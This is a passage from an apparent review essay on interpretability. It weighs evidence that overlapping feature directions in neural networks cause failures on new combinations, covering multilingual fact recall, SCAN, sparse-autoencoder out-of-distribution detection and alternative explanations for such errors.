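| Chinese | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.081 |
| Ukrainian | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.181 |
| Japanese | 0.61 | 0.70 | −0.267 |
| Vietnamese | 0.63 | 0.72 | −0.191 |
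| Korean | 0.71 | 0.77 | −0.088 |

CI had higher average precision than the failure rate in all ten languages. The average precision nearly doubled in Dutch and rose from 0.71 to 0.77 in Korean. Results for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were similar, except that CI did not outperform the failure rate on Chinese questions in Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may represent facts directly in Chinese because of its bilingual training.

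These predictions could be useful even if overlap does not cause the errors. A developer who can afford to translate only a few thousand questions into Dutch would find more errors by starting with those with high CI.

### Does overlap cause these failures?

A third factor could produce both high CI and wrong answers. In SCAN, training on fewer distinct commands lowered accuracy and made the representations cluster by role, with actions such as "jump" and "walk" close together. A model trained on only a few commands containing "jump" may have learned little that distinguishes it from "walk", which could explain both changes.

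Lu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing commands within a single model, so the training data are the same for every command. They also report that command length and how often words occur together in training do not explain the result. However, the model may have learned some words less well than others. Poor learning could both leave a word close to similar words and cause errors, even if the closeness itself does not cause them.

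The effect of width suggests that interference explains only part of the errors. With 4% of the commands in training, accuracy rose from 16.9% at 8 dimensions to 70.3% at 12 and 79.4% at 32, as we would expect if the narrowest models had too few dimensions. SCAN commands use only 13 words, so a model with 32 dimensions can give each word its own perpendicular direction. It may need more features for word order and other purposes, but accuracy was no higher at 64 dimensions (79.2%). Training on 8% of the commands instead of 4% raised accuracy at 64 dimensions to 95.7%, so most of the remaining errors came from too little variety in the training data.

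The angles are also uncertain because Lu and colleagues estimate them from activation vectors that contain more than the concept of interest. For SCAN, they average the activations at a word over many commands. Suppose two words are represented by perpendicular vectors of length 1, and both averages also include the same context vector, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to both word vectors. The cosine between the averages is then 0.5, although the cosine between the word vectors is 0.

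In the language models, Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting the activation vectors into clusters, such as prompts of the same type, and subtracting each cluster's average. Without this correction, higher CI goes with more correct answers on the two-step questions (a correlation of +0.178 instead of −0.210). Lu and colleagues found that the relation was negative within groups of similar questions, and that differences between the groups hid this. This is a plausible reason for the correction, but they identified the clusters by looking at plots, so the overall result depends partly on how they drew the groups.

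Another of their results suggests that CI may partly measure how hard a topic is. They calculated how much each of 20 topics, such as national capitals, overlaps with each language, and compared this overlap with accuracy. The correlation was negative in all eleven languages but statistically significant only in Russian, Japanese, Korean and English. In English it was −0.46, stronger than in most of the other languages, even though answering a question in English does not require the model to transfer a fact from English. This objection applies less to the tests on individual facts, which include only facts that the model can recall in English. But the model might still be more likely to fail in Dutch on facts that it barely knows in English.

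In the text model of Prieto and colleagues, features that often occur together overlap and help each other, which is called constructive interference, while Lu and colleagues associate overlap with failure. The two findings are compatible if the tasks differ. Overlap can help a network register that "Christmas" and "December" are both present, but it can hurt when the network must keep features apart, for example to determine which of two actions comes first. Overlap that helps in common combinations may also cause errors in rare ones. One could test this by sorting questions by how often their concepts occur together in training. If the interference account is right, CI should predict errors best among the rare combinations.

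Changing the angle between two feature directions and measuring the errors would give stronger evidence. For example, one could train two copies of a SCAN model on the same commands and add a penalty to one copy that pushes the directions of "jump" and "twice" together. If that copy were less accurate than the other on new commands containing both words, but not on commands containing only one of them, the overlap would be the likely cause. The digit classifier comes close to this experiment because its two branches share the same features and only one compresses them, but the compression changes all the overlaps at once rather than the overlap of one chosen pair.

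### Familiar features in unfamiliar images

SAEs could show whether natural changes in conditions combine features that rarely occur together in training. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied SAEs to two ImageNet classifiers, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. They wanted to detect unfamiliar images, including pictures of objects outside the classifiers' classes and damaged versions of ordinary photographs.

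The method first averages the SAE activations of the training images in each class. For a new image, it calculates the cosine similarity between the image's SAE activations and the average for the class that the network predicts. It repeats this at several layers and averages the results. A low score marks the image as unfamiliar.

With the vision transformer, the method scored a randomly chosen ordinary image higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one 92.4% of the time, averaged over eight datasets of unfamiliar objects and textures. The best of seven other methods averaged 89.4%. With ResNet-50, the lead was much smaller, at 89.6% to 89.3%. Damaged photographs were easier to separate from ordinary ones in earlier layers than in the last layer, where the two largely overlapped.

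Karmacharya and colleagues conclude that familiar and unfamiliar images activate distinct sets of features. However, their score cannot reliably detect new combinations of familiar features. Suppose that half the training images of a class activate features A and B, and the other half activate C and D, each with activation 1. The class average is then 0.5 for each of the four features. An image with A and C, a pair that never occurred in training, has the same cosine with this average (0.71) as an image with A and B.

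Another result in the study fits the interference account more closely. Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model describe what each SAE feature responds to, then checked whether the descriptions of an image's active features matched its content. The descriptions matched ordinary images better than unfamiliar ones. Interference could explain this, because it would activate features for things that are not in the image. But the SAE may instead be capturing the classifier's representations of unfamiliar images poorly, as it may for attacked images, even if those representations are correct.

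Testing the hypothesis about rare co-activation would require images in which every feature is familiar and only the pairings are new. One could then count the rare pairs in each image, as suggested earlier for attacked images, and compare the counts for images the network classifies correctly with the counts for those it gets wrong. Pictures of objects the network has never seen are less suitable because they may contain features it cannot represent.

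### Errors without interference

A network can also fail on a new combination even when it reads every feature correctly. Suppose that fur and windows have perpendicular directions, and that a classifier's score for "cat" is the activation of fur, while its score for "building" is twice the activation of windows. If each training picture contains only one of the two features, the classifier makes no errors that would lead training to adjust the relative size of the two weights. It then labels a picture of a cat in front of a window "building", by a score of 2 to 1, when both features have activation 1.

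In the example with the cat, both readouts are exactly right, and the error comes from the weights that turn them into an answer. With interference, the network misreads at least one feature, as the squeezed branch did when it activated the features for a 5. The cat error still resembles one from interference, because it appears only when two familiar features occur in a new combination. Lu and colleagues measured only whether the final answers were correct, so their experiments cannot distinguish the two.

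A network may also never have learned one of the features. In the text model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found 522 words that a linear decoder could recover reasonably well and another 4,073 that required a non-linear one. Most of the remaining 5,405 words were probably not represented well enough for either decoder to recover. But even poorly reconstructed words tended to lie near words of similar meaning, so a sensible direction does not prove that the network has learned the feature. For example, a medical term can lie near other medical terms because the model has learned which words usually surround it, even though the model barely represents whether that term is present.

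Lu and colleagues left out questions whose separate steps the model being tested could not answer. Testing each feature alone is a similar check, but it can be misleading. The model that reconstructed "Beatles" fairly well in ordinary passages almost completely missed the word when it stood alone. It is safer to test a feature first in its usual context, then change the context while keeping the feature the same.

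The order of computation can also cause errors on questions that require two steps. A transformer has to identify George Orwell before it can recall his birth year. If it identifies him only after the layers that could have recalled the year, it will fail even if all the feature directions are perpendicular. One could test for this by copying the activation vector that represents Orwell into an earlier layer. If the model then gives the right year, the original error probably came from identifying him too late.
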